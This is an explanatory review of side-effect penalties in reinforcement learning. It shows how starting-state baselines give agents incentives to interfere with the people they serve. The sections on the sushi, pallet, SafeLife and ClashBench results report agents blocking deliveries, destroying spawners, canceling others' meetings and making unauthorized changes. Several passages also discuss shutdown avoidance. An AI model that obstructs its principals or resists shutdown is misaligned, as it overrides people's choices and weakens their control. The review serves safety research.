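# When side-effect penalties treat the people an AI serves as disturbances

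## Side-effect penalties, baselines and disturbances

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact measure or impact regularizer, is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings. It is meant to make the agent finish its task without causing damage that the task doesn't require. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. The main difficulty with such a penalty is that people also change the surroundings, for example by eating the food, moving the furniture or switching the machine off. If the penalty counts their changes as well as the agent's own, the agent can earn more reward by stopping people from making them.

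*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes what has become the standard example of a side effect. A robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Going around takes longer and the reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible harm beforehand. A reward that covers one aspect of the world implies indifference to the rest, and an agent trained on it may do major damage for a tiny gain. The paper also gives a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average. The present state of the world may already reflect what people want, so disrupting it will more often make things worse than better. These arguments make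 a single, general penalty on change appealing.

More capable systems still need side-effect penalties. *RLVP* (2026) describes language-model agents doing system administration and customer service under rules such as "read before you mutate". Agents rewarded only for outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When violations were also penalized, agents followed the rules in almost every episode and still had a high success rate. These designers already knew what to forbid, which made their problem easier than designing a general side-effect penalty that has to work without such a list.

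### The penalty formula

The *agent* is the system that picks actions. A *state* $s$ describes the world at one moment, and an *action* $a$ is something the agent can do there, including nothing at all. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking that action in that state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The agent looks for the *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest discounted total reward.

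Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares it with. The *deviation measure* $d$ expresses their difference as a number, and $\beta$ sets how much that number weighs against the task. The baseline can be the world as the agent first found it (the starting-state baseline), as it would be now if the agent had never acted (the inaction baseline), or as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

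A designer might penalize irreversible changes rather than forbid them because some tasks require them. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette. The robot can reach its destination without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict ban would rule out the omelette however much the robot's owner wanted it. With a penalty, the robot can still make the omelette if the task reward is large enough.

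For example, suppose the detour around the vase reduces the agent's reward by 1, the omelette adds 50, and a broken vase and a set of broken eggs each count as a deviation of 1. With $\beta = 5$, the agent walks around the vase, because it loses 1 instead of 5, and still cooks, because it gains 50 minus 5. With $\beta = 0.5$ it breaks the vase, and with $\beta = 60$ it doesn't cook. Any value between 1 and 50 gives the behavior the designer wants, but the designer has to find that range.

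The experiments in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) show the upper limit on the weight, which the paper calls $\lambda$. Reaching the goal earned 1 but ended the episode, which incurred the full penalty of $\lambda$, so the net reward was $1 - \lambda$. Above $\lambda = 1$, the agent never went to the goal. The paper suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that the early errors are at least errors of inaction.

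Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. Outside a test environment, a designer has no such measure to use for tuning. Because $\beta$ was tuned this way, a poor choice of $\beta$ is unlikely to be the reason when a penalty fails in these experiments.

The same trade-off appears in current work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents ask one another for favors, some of which damage the work of a team that isn't there to object. An explicit penalty cut the rate of harm among these trap favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula of the same shape, outcome minus $\beta$ times a harm rate,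 with a reference action in place of the baseline. However, it penalizes harm, whereas a general side-effect penalty penalizes change, including change that somebody wanted.

### Measuring the deviation

The obvious deviation measure, how much of the world has changed, depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant environment under one description and a constantly changing one under another. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), repeats a worse case, in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift.

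Three widely discussed measures avoid this by counting what the agent could still bring about. The simplest is *unreachability*: how hard would it be to get back to the baseline? Krakovna and colleagues first define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for those steps. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation is then

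$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t).$$

Suppose $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and the agent has moved a chair that it could put back in two steps. Reachability is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the deviation is 0.19. If the agent has smashed a vase and cannot restore it, reachability is 0 and the deviation is 1. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the deviation for the chair is 0, and only irreversible changes count.

But the penalty also cannot exceed 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without any further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways to a spot where the agent can still move it. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box even after moving it back. The unreachability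 penalty was therefore at its maximum for both routes, so the agent took the short one and scored 0, where 1 is optimal, with every baseline the researchers tested.

*Relative reachability* repairs this by looking at every state, where unreachability looks only at the baseline. If the world has $n$ possible states $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the loss for each one is how much harder it has become to reach,

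$$\ell_i = \max\big(R(s'_t;z_i) - R(s_t;z_i),\,0\big),$$

and the deviation is the average loss:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}.$$

Suppose a room has two vases that the agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, and both broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$, an agent in the untouched room can reach all four. After breaking the left vase it can reach two, so the deviation is $2/4 = 0.5$. After breaking both it can reach one, and the deviation is 0.75. Breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty, but less than breaking the first did. The imbalance grows with more vases. In a room with a hundred, the first breakage adds 0.5 and the other ninety-nine together add less than 0.5. This happens because every state has equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that weights learned from human feedback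 could reflect which states people value.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ that it does not actually pursue. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under that goal if it took action $a$ now and then pursued the goal as well as it could. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, and divides by a scale so that the units cancel:

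$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, displaying the vase and crossing the room quickly. If the agent does nothing, it could earn 10 on the first and 6 on the second. If it smashes the vase, it could earn 0 and 8. The changes of 10 and 2 add up to 12, and dividing by the scale, $10 + 6 = 16$, gives 0.75. At Turner and colleagues' default weight of $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty for smashing the vase is about 0.5, half of what their agents earn for reaching the goal.

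The auxiliary goals do not have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, thirty by default, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in a test environment. They attribute this to overlap between abilities, since an action that ruins the agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to ruin its ability to achieve many others, including whatever goal the designer should have specified. Both AUP and relative reachability came close to the optimal score in the box test.

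Relative reachability penalizes only decreases, because of its $\max(\cdot, 0)$, while the absolute value in AUP penalizes increases as well. In the vase example, a decrease-only version would ignore the gain of 2 in crossing speed and give $10/16$. Designers can attach either rule to either measure, and both rules have drawbacks. Turner and colleagues penalize increases to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, avoiding shutdown leaves it with more abilities than the baseline, which a decrease-only penalty ignores. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the absolute version can discourage changes that people would welcome. If the agent makes a repair that opens a blocked corridor, it is penalized for gaining new options just as it would be for losing some.

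All of these formulas measure what the *agent* can do. Naiff and Goel call AUP and the reachability measures "indexical" for this reason, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. Often this makes no difference, since a smashed vase is lost to both the robot and its owner. But if the owner gives the vase to a friend, she has done what she wanted, and the robot can no longer reach any state with the vase on the shelf. Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for avoiding harm to others. They saw no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, but the formulas have no term for whether anyone likes it.

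### Disturbances and principals

Control engineers, who design thermostats, autopilots and chemical plants, have a word for outside influences that a machine should cancel. A disturbance, according to O'Reilly's *Common Feedback Architectures*, is any effect that tends to drive the system "away from its desired operating point". The desired value itself is the *set point*. In the textbook chapter *Controller Design*, the aim of the whole exercise is to keep the process near its set point in spite of disturbances, and the algebra shows how feedback does this. If $P$ is the response of the process to a push and $C$ is the strength of the controller's correction, a disturbance $D$ moves the process by

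$$\frac{P}{1+PC}\,D.$$

With $P = 1$, a disturbance of 1 shifts the process by 1 if there is no controller, and by only 0.1 if $C = 9$. (This treats $P$ and $C$ as plain numbers; in a real loop they vary with frequency.) A stronger controller reduces the effect of the disturbance more, which is good engineering in this setting.

Control Engineering's *Noise and disturbances in process control* uses the example of a truck in a crosswind. Curves in the road change where the truck should be, so they are changes of set point and the driver follows them. The wind is a disturbance, and the driver steers against it. A person can affect a control loop in both ways, and the one who changes a thermostat's set point may well be the same one who disturbs the room's temperature by opening a window for fresh air.

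Engineers also prefer to deal with a disturbance before it arrives. The trade magazine SA Instrumentation & Control advises readers to try first to eliminate certain disturbances at their source, and Control Global's tips on disturbance dynamics begin with eliminating all manual actions. This is sound advice in a refinery, but when the person an AI serves is the source of the disturbance, eliminating it there means getting that person to stop.

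AI researchers call that person a *principal*. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith use the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Anthropic lists itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Bystanders are not principals, though their interests also count. In control terms, a principal's instructions belong with the set point.

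A side-effect penalty treats a principal as a disturbance when the principal's own action increases the agent's penalty and the agent can reduce it by blocking the person, undoing what they did, steering them toward something else or avoiding their corrections. This describes an incentive, which can exist even if the agent has no view of people and doesn't distinguish them from other sources of change, such as the weather.

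The incentive fits in one line. Let $c$ be the extra deviation that the person's action causes. Let $q_0$ be the probability that they go ahead if the agent leaves them alone, $q_1$ the probability if it gets in their way, and $e$ the reward the agent gives up by doing so. Getting in the way pays whenever

$$\beta\, c\,(q_0 - q_1) > e.$$

In the example of the owner and her vase, suppose $\beta = 5$ and $c = 1$. She will probably give the vase away ($q_0 = 0.8$), but probably not if the robot has locked it in a cupboard ($q_1 = 0.1$), and locking it up loses the robot 1 unit of reward. The left side is 3.5, which is more than 1, so the robot locks the cupboard. Lowering $\beta$ is a poor remedy, because with these numbers the incentive disappears only when $\beta$ falls below about 1.4, and below 1 the robot goes back to walking through vases. It is better to change $c$, by choosing a baseline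 and a deviation measure under which the owner's decision adds nothing to the robot's penalty.

It is sometimes fine for a robot to cancel the effects of a person's action. If the owner knocks the vase with her elbow, she'll be glad if the robot catches it. The problem is when the robot cancels changes that people intend, or would endorse if asked.

This failure differs from both ignoring people and harming them by accident. With no penalty, the box-moving robot ignores its owner, because what she does with her vase has no effect on its reward ($c = 0$) and it gains nothing by stopping her. In accidental harm, a person happens to be in the agent's way, and the agent would do just as well if they were somewhere else.

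Turner and colleagues tested for accidents and for interference separately. In one grid world, a person paces back and forth across the route to the goal, and the agent should avoid bumping into them. In another, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should let it arrive. An agent with no penalty bumped into the pacing person and left the pallet alone. An AUP agent with the starting-state baseline avoided the person but went out of its way to stop the pallet. The full version of AUP, with the stepwise inaction baseline, passed both tests, so a penalty can prevent accidents without causing interference. But the starting-state agent stopped the pallet only because of the same penalty that kept it from bumping into the person.

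## Penalties that reward stopping people from changing things

The agent that stopped the pallet did what Amodei and colleagues had predicted three years earlier. They considered the simplest side-effect penalty, the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state and the agent's starting state, and called it "very naive". An agent with this penalty would avoid changing its surroundings, but would also resist changes from every other source, including natural processes and "the actions of any other agents". Later papers call this *interference*. The agent departs from its default course to prevent a change that people or nature would make, and does so to reduce its penalty, not to complete the task.

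Suppose a woman asks her kitchen robot to mop the floor while a cake sits on the counter. With a starting-state baseline, the penalty compares the kitchen with how it was when the robot started, for as long as the robot works. If she cuts a slice of cake, the kitchen no longer matches the baseline, and the penalty rises just as it would if the robot had dropped the cake. If the robot first puts the cake out of her reach, the penalty doesn't rise.

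Designers have had reasons to use the starting state as the baseline anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that it requires no computation, whereas an inaction baseline requires simulating the world without the agent. It also fits the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. According to Krakovna and colleagues, earlier safe-exploration research used it for agents that learn to return to where they began.

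### Four premises

The argument that such a penalty leads to interference has four premises:

1. The penalty depends on the state of the world and not on who or what caused it.
2. People change the state while the agent is working.
3. The agent can prevent some of these changes.
4. The agent saves more on the penalty than it loses by preventing them.

If all four hold, the agent earns more by getting in people's way.

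The penalty ignores causes because the deviation $d(s_t; s_0)$ compares only two states, and a cake missing a slice is the same state whoever ate the slice. Turner and colleagues note that a starting-state penalty can even count the moving hands of a clock against the agent. The deviation measure affects which human actions count. Relative reachability without discounting mainly penalizes the agent for human actions it can't reverse, such as eating, spending and giving things away. With an inaction baseline, a person eating the slice adds no penalty, because the slice is then missing from both states being compared.

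Krakovna and colleagues say that starting-state penalties work well where the agent is the only source of change. A robot in a locked storeroom might meet this condition, but an agent that works among the people it serves hardly ever does.

The agent's ability to prevent changes matters because a penalty that is the same whatever the agent does can't affect its choice. If the mopping robot can't reach the counter, the missing slice raises its penalty but gives it no reason to act differently. Weak agents may be harmless for this reason alone, but this protection shrinks as agents gain access and skill.

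The last premise concerns the inequality from the previous section, $\beta c(q_0 - q_1) > e$. A starting-state penalty makes the left side larger than it looks, because the penalty applies again at every step while the deviation lasts. Suppose that the missing slice counts as a deviation of 0.1, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The penalty is 0.1 at the first step, but over a very long run the discounted total is $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. If the robot were sure that hiding the cake would work, it would give up 9 units of task reward to do it. A short task or a small $\beta$ can reverse the inequality. The robot then leaves the cake alone, but only because hiding it would lose more reward than it would save in penalties.

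### A formal definition

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a definition of an interference incentive that researchers can check by calculation. They start from a *baseline policy* $\pi'$, the default course of action, such as doing nothing. They then set the task reward to zero everywhere, which leaves only the extra term that the designer added to discourage side effects, $r_{\text{aux}}$. (For a penalty, this term is negative.) The value of a policy $\pi$ is now

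$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right].$$

An interference incentive exists if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the default:

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

The default policy is not optimal for the side-effect term alone. An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default, so any gain from doing so must come from the side-effect term.

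The definition describes an incentive to interfere, but an agent with that incentive may not act on it, because interfering could sacrifice too much reward on a real task. The definition also doesn't mention people, so it covers both a robot that shields the cake from its owner and one that shields it from flies, although the owner would object only to the first.

Chance makes the definition harder to apply. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should let the person knock it over that one time, and should not break it itself the other nine times. Comparing the room with an average over all ten would give the agent a reason to stop the person, because in the average the vase is mostly intact. The researchers would rather compare the room with what was going to happen on that particular occasion. A simulator can do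 this by replaying the same random numbers, but they say it is unclear how to do it outside one.

### The two-state example

The 2020 paper illustrates the definition with a world that has only two states. It uses a reward for keeping future tasks possible in place of a penalty for losing options. While the current task continues, the agent receives

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\beta \sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

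at every step. Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the agent's next task will be to reach state $i$. $V_i(s)$ is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps the agent would need to get there, or 0 if it can't. Like relative reachability, this term counts what the agent could still bring about, but it doesn't compare the result with any baseline.

The two states are $x_0$, in which the cake is whole, and $x_1$, in which someone has eaten it. (The cake is added for illustration; the original states are abstract.) By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and stays there, but the agent can act to keep it in $x_0$. The agent can reach both states from $x_0$, so $V_0 = 1$ and $V_1 = \gamma$. It can reach only $x_1$ from $x_1$, so $V_0 = 0$ and $V_1 = 1$.

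Whatever the agent does, it starts in $x_0$ and collects the same first payment. After that, the two policies are worth

$$\text{staying: } \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big), \qquad \text{default: } \gamma\beta F(1).$$

Staying wins whenever $F(0) + \gamma F(1) > F(1)$, which simplifies to

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal weights of 0.5, staying is worth $0.99 \times (0.5 + 0.495)\,\beta$, or about $0.985\beta$, and the default is worth $0.495\beta$. Preventing the change almost doubles the agent's return. At this discount factor, staying has a higher return than the default as long as a task that needs the whole cake is more than one hundredth as likely as a task that needs it gone.

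The margin is so wide because waiting barely reduces the agent's reward. While the cake is whole, the agent can still bring about the other state one step later, at a loss of 1%. Once someone has eaten it, one of the two futures is permanently out of reach. An agent that earns reward for open options will therefore usually prefer that nobody uses them up. Krakovna and colleagues expect that an agent maximizing *empowerment*, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its environment, would likewise avoid irreversible side effects but have an incentive to interfere.

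### The sushi experiments

Krakovna and colleagues had already built a test for interference in their 2018 paper, a grid world representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt moves a dish one square to the right, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and there is no penalty for moving. It can avoid the dish by going left and then down, or it can step into the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the task gives the agent no reason to touch the dish.

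The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated this with 20 random seeds. They used a hidden score on which 1 is the best behavior and 0 means that the agent took the dish away. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to prefer either route and sometimes took the one through the dish. With a starting-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0, so penalties meant to make them more careful made them behave worse than no penalty. With the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, agents with the same penalties scored close to 1. Discounting distant states or penalizing increases as well as decreases made little difference, which leaves the baseline as the cause.

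However, this experiment can't show how much an agent would sacrifice to interfere. Both routes are equally long, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering ($e = 0$), and any positive weight on the penalty is enough to make it do so. This is also why tuning the weight didn't stop these agents from interfering.

The cruder unreachability measure did not produce interference, even with the starting-state baseline. In this restaurant the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is at its maximum on either route and the agent behaves much as if there were no penalty.

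This happens only because of the layout. In the two-state world, unreachability is 0 while the cake is whole and 1 once someone has eaten it, so an agent with this penalty would gain by stopping people from eating the cake. The penalty gives the agent a reason to interfere with people unless the starting state is already unrecoverable.

In the 2020 paper's new version of the restaurant, the fastest path to the goal avoids the dish, so the agent has to take a longer path to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues compared agents with no side-effect term, a reward for being able to return to the start (reversibility), or the future-task reward from the two-state example. They tested the future-task reward with and without a baseline policy, which removes credit for any future task that doing nothing would have made impossible. The table gives the average number of incidents per episode after training.

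| Side-effect term | Dish taken from the diner | Vase broken | Box stuck in corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, neural approximation, no baseline policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Future tasks, neural approximation, with baseline policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

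Without a baseline policy, the agent took the longer path and removed the dish in every episode. This is stronger evidence than the 2018 result, because interfering now took the agent longer. However, the researchers gave the side-effect term the largest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, and a large weight makes interference more likely. In these tests, adding the baseline policy stopped the interference without increasing the number of broken vases or stuck boxes.

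The last two rows matter for larger problems. The exact calculation ran out of memory on the biggest puzzle in the study, so the researchers also trained a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could reach each goal. With this approximation and a baseline policy, the agent still took the dish about once in twenty episodes. The proof that a baseline policy removes the incentive assumes exact values and no randomness, and neither assumption would hold for a learning agent in a real building.

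### The pallet test

The pallet test isolates the baseline more cleanly. Touching the pallet blocks it and subtracts 2 from the agent's hidden score. Turner and colleagues were thinking of a factory, where a robotic assistant shouldn't get in the workers' way.

Six of the seven agents left the pallet alone, including four versions of AUP and one agent that used relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The seventh, the starting-state agent, differed from the full version of AUP only in its baseline. Both used the same auxiliary goals, penalty weight and perfect model of the world, and both planned nine steps ahead.

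The diner in the sushi test and the worker in the pallet test make no decisions and can't object or move the agent aside. The agent intercepts an object on its way to them, but never restrains or misleads anyone. These are toy experiments from 2018 to 2020, in worlds with a handful of squares. They show that the incentive exists and that learning agents find it, but not how often it would arise in a kitchen or a factory.

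### Larger environments and language-model agents

The closest thing to a larger test is SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells come alive or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. The agent learns with a neural network and has to build or remove patterns. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. The researchers gave some agents a starting-state penalty, under which they lost $\lambda$ for every cell that differed from its starting value and gained $\lambda$ for restoring one.

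Wainwright and Eckersley report that in a region containing only spawners, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them make new patterns. On levels where the task was to remove patterns, disruption of the yellow cells was 0.09 without a penalty, about what random variation alone produces. With the penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$, it was 0.91. The agent still did nearly as much of its task (0.70 of the maximum, down from 0.76) but took 988 steps on average, up from 131. At $\lambda = 1.5$, disruption fell back to 0.11 because the agent had almost stopped acting. The effect was much weaker when the task was to build patterns. Disruption stayed near 0.1 up to $\lambda = 1.0$ and then reached only 0.27.

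SafeLife therefore extends the result to neural networks and a far bigger world, but a spawner isn't a person and has no interest in its yellow cells. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used the same environment and found a different failure. In levels without spawners, a starting-state penalty did well on side effects and beat AUP on some tasks. With spawners, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. Wainwright and Eckersley suggest that a penalty like this can stop an agent from learning because it looks random to the agent and drowns out the reward for the task. In a busy environment, a starting-state penalty may therefore keep an agent from learning its task before the agent learns to obstruct anyone.

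Since then, most researchers have stopped using this baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that recent work mainly used the two inaction baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects the starting state as a baseline because it might penalize changes the agent did not cause. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes the side-effect measures themselves as limited to fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require an agent that can observe the whole state. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents, with doing nothing or deferring as the default, but they measured how often the agents broke rules, not whether the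 agents hindered anyone.

No one appears to have tested whether a side-effect penalty makes a language-model agent interfere with people. Several 2026 benchmarks are related but measure something else. *HarvestBench* (2026), which places itself in the tradition of the grid-world tests, measures what agents will give up to avoid killing animals. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task that needed a resource already in use for someone else's task. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other task failed. One agent, asked to book a room for a client meeting, canceled a team's recurring meeting to get it. Xie and colleagues call such behavior deliberate interference, but it doesn't meet the 2020 definition, which requires that interference serve some purpose other than completing the agent's task.

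If someone turned these benchmarks' scores into penalties, the agent's incentives would depend on how each benchmark scores side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that agents handling email, calendars and support tickets made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. Its scoring program checks only the agent's own changes against a list of what the user had allowed, so a penalty based on that score would not apply when a user edited her own calendar. One of the two main scores in ClashBench depends on whether the other task is still healthy at the end, whatever the reason. A penalty for failing that check would also apply when the task's owner decided to stop it. An agent with enough access to the machine could then avoid the penalty by preventing the owner from stopping her own task.

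## Comparing with a world where the agent does nothing

An inaction baseline is the usual way to keep a penalty from rewarding interference, because it cancels out changes people would have made anyway. Amodei and colleagues suggested an early version, which compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a very passive policy $\pi_{null}$, such as a robot standing still. Computing such a baseline requires working out what people would have done without the agent, which nobody can observe.

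### Never on, or on and idle

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the agent on. To give that world a real probability, they send the switch-on signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ means that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ that it doesn't. The designers describe the world with millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. The penalty is the largest difference between the probabilities of any combination of values $V$ in the two cases:

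$$R = \max_V \big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

They use probabilities because small causes can have large effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, and partly because of this he votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides a very close election. Since nobody could have predicted this from the breakfast, the probabilities barely differ and the penalty is close to zero.

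Krakovna and colleagues instead give the agent an explicit do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step. Their baseline is the world in which the agent takes that action at every step. For an AI that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest that doing nothing could mean outputting an empty string.

These two versions of inaction can differ when people are around because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. The owner of an idle mopping robot might wait for it to start, but if it had never come on, she might have mopped the floor herself. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people whose AI fails to start will probably just try again. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* adds that they may decide the design doesn't work and try another one. The baseline would then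 include the effects of a different AI. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions, but this wouldn't work for a robot that has to move around a kitchen to mop it.

### The proof for a world without chance

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues proved that a baseline policy removes every interference incentive, as they define it, when the environment is deterministic. The proof uses their reward for keeping future tasks possible. They add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy for the same number of steps as the real agent. For each possible next task, both agents head for the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the real agent needs $N_i(s_T)$ steps and the reference agent needs $N_i(s'_T)$,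 the credit for task $i$ is

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}.$$

Because $\gamma$ is below 1, more steps mean less credit, so the credit can never exceed $\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly that maximum for every task at every step. No other policy can earn more in total:

$$W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

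In the two-state cake world, guarding the cake was worth about $0.985\beta$ and letting someone eat it was worth $0.495\beta$. With the baseline policy, the reference agent is in the state where the cake has been eaten, and it can't return to the state where the cake is whole. Guarding the cake therefore earns nothing for tasks that need it whole. For tasks that need it gone, the guarding agent takes one step more than the reference agent. Guarding is now worth $0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.5\,\beta$, or about $0.490\beta$, slightly less than letting someone eat the cake.

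A simpler argument covers other penalties, including unreachability, relative reachability and AUP. If the deviation is never negative and is zero when the two states are identical, an agent that always does nothing in a deterministic world has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

The result assumes that the agent knows what would happen by default. In the 2020 experiments, the agent estimated this from its own experience of doing nothing. If it had not yet tried doing nothing in a state, it assumed that the state would stay the same. In the grid worlds, this worked about as well as an exact model. But in a kitchen, it would partly bring back the starting-state problem. If the robot has never waited to see what its owner does with a cake, it assumes as its baseline that she would leave the cake alone, so it again has a reason to guard the cake.

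### When doing nothing is dangerous or undefined

Krakovna's talk slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that if a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops, the result may be far from passive. They suggested replacing the null policy with one that is known to be safe but does the task less well, and improving that policy from there.

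The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of a car on a winding road. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the default at any moment is a crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues add that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

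The two groups disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say it only has to represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't held responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. The second view makes sense for the cake, because a robot shouldn't overrule its owner whenever her choice is unsafe or unwise. It is less convincing for the car, because the driver is relying on the agent once she has handed over the wheel, and most people would blame the agent if it let go and the car crashed.

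Another possible default is to hand control back to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy in which the reference point for performance is an agent that always delegates to a human. A designer could use the same idea for a side-effect penalty if a driver is ready to take over.

The operator of a software agent can also abuse the choice of default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for the changes an agent makes to things like ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, compared with a null action. A contract fixes the null action for each situation in advance, so the operator can't wait to see the charge and then pick whichever default makes the agent's effects look smallest. The parties still have to agree on a sensible default.

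### The unpredictable person

The theorem also assumes that nothing happens by chance, so it doesn't cover Krakovna and colleagues' example of a person who knocks over a vase one time in ten. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, and the penalty counts only losses. If the baseline averages over everything the person might do, its value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$.

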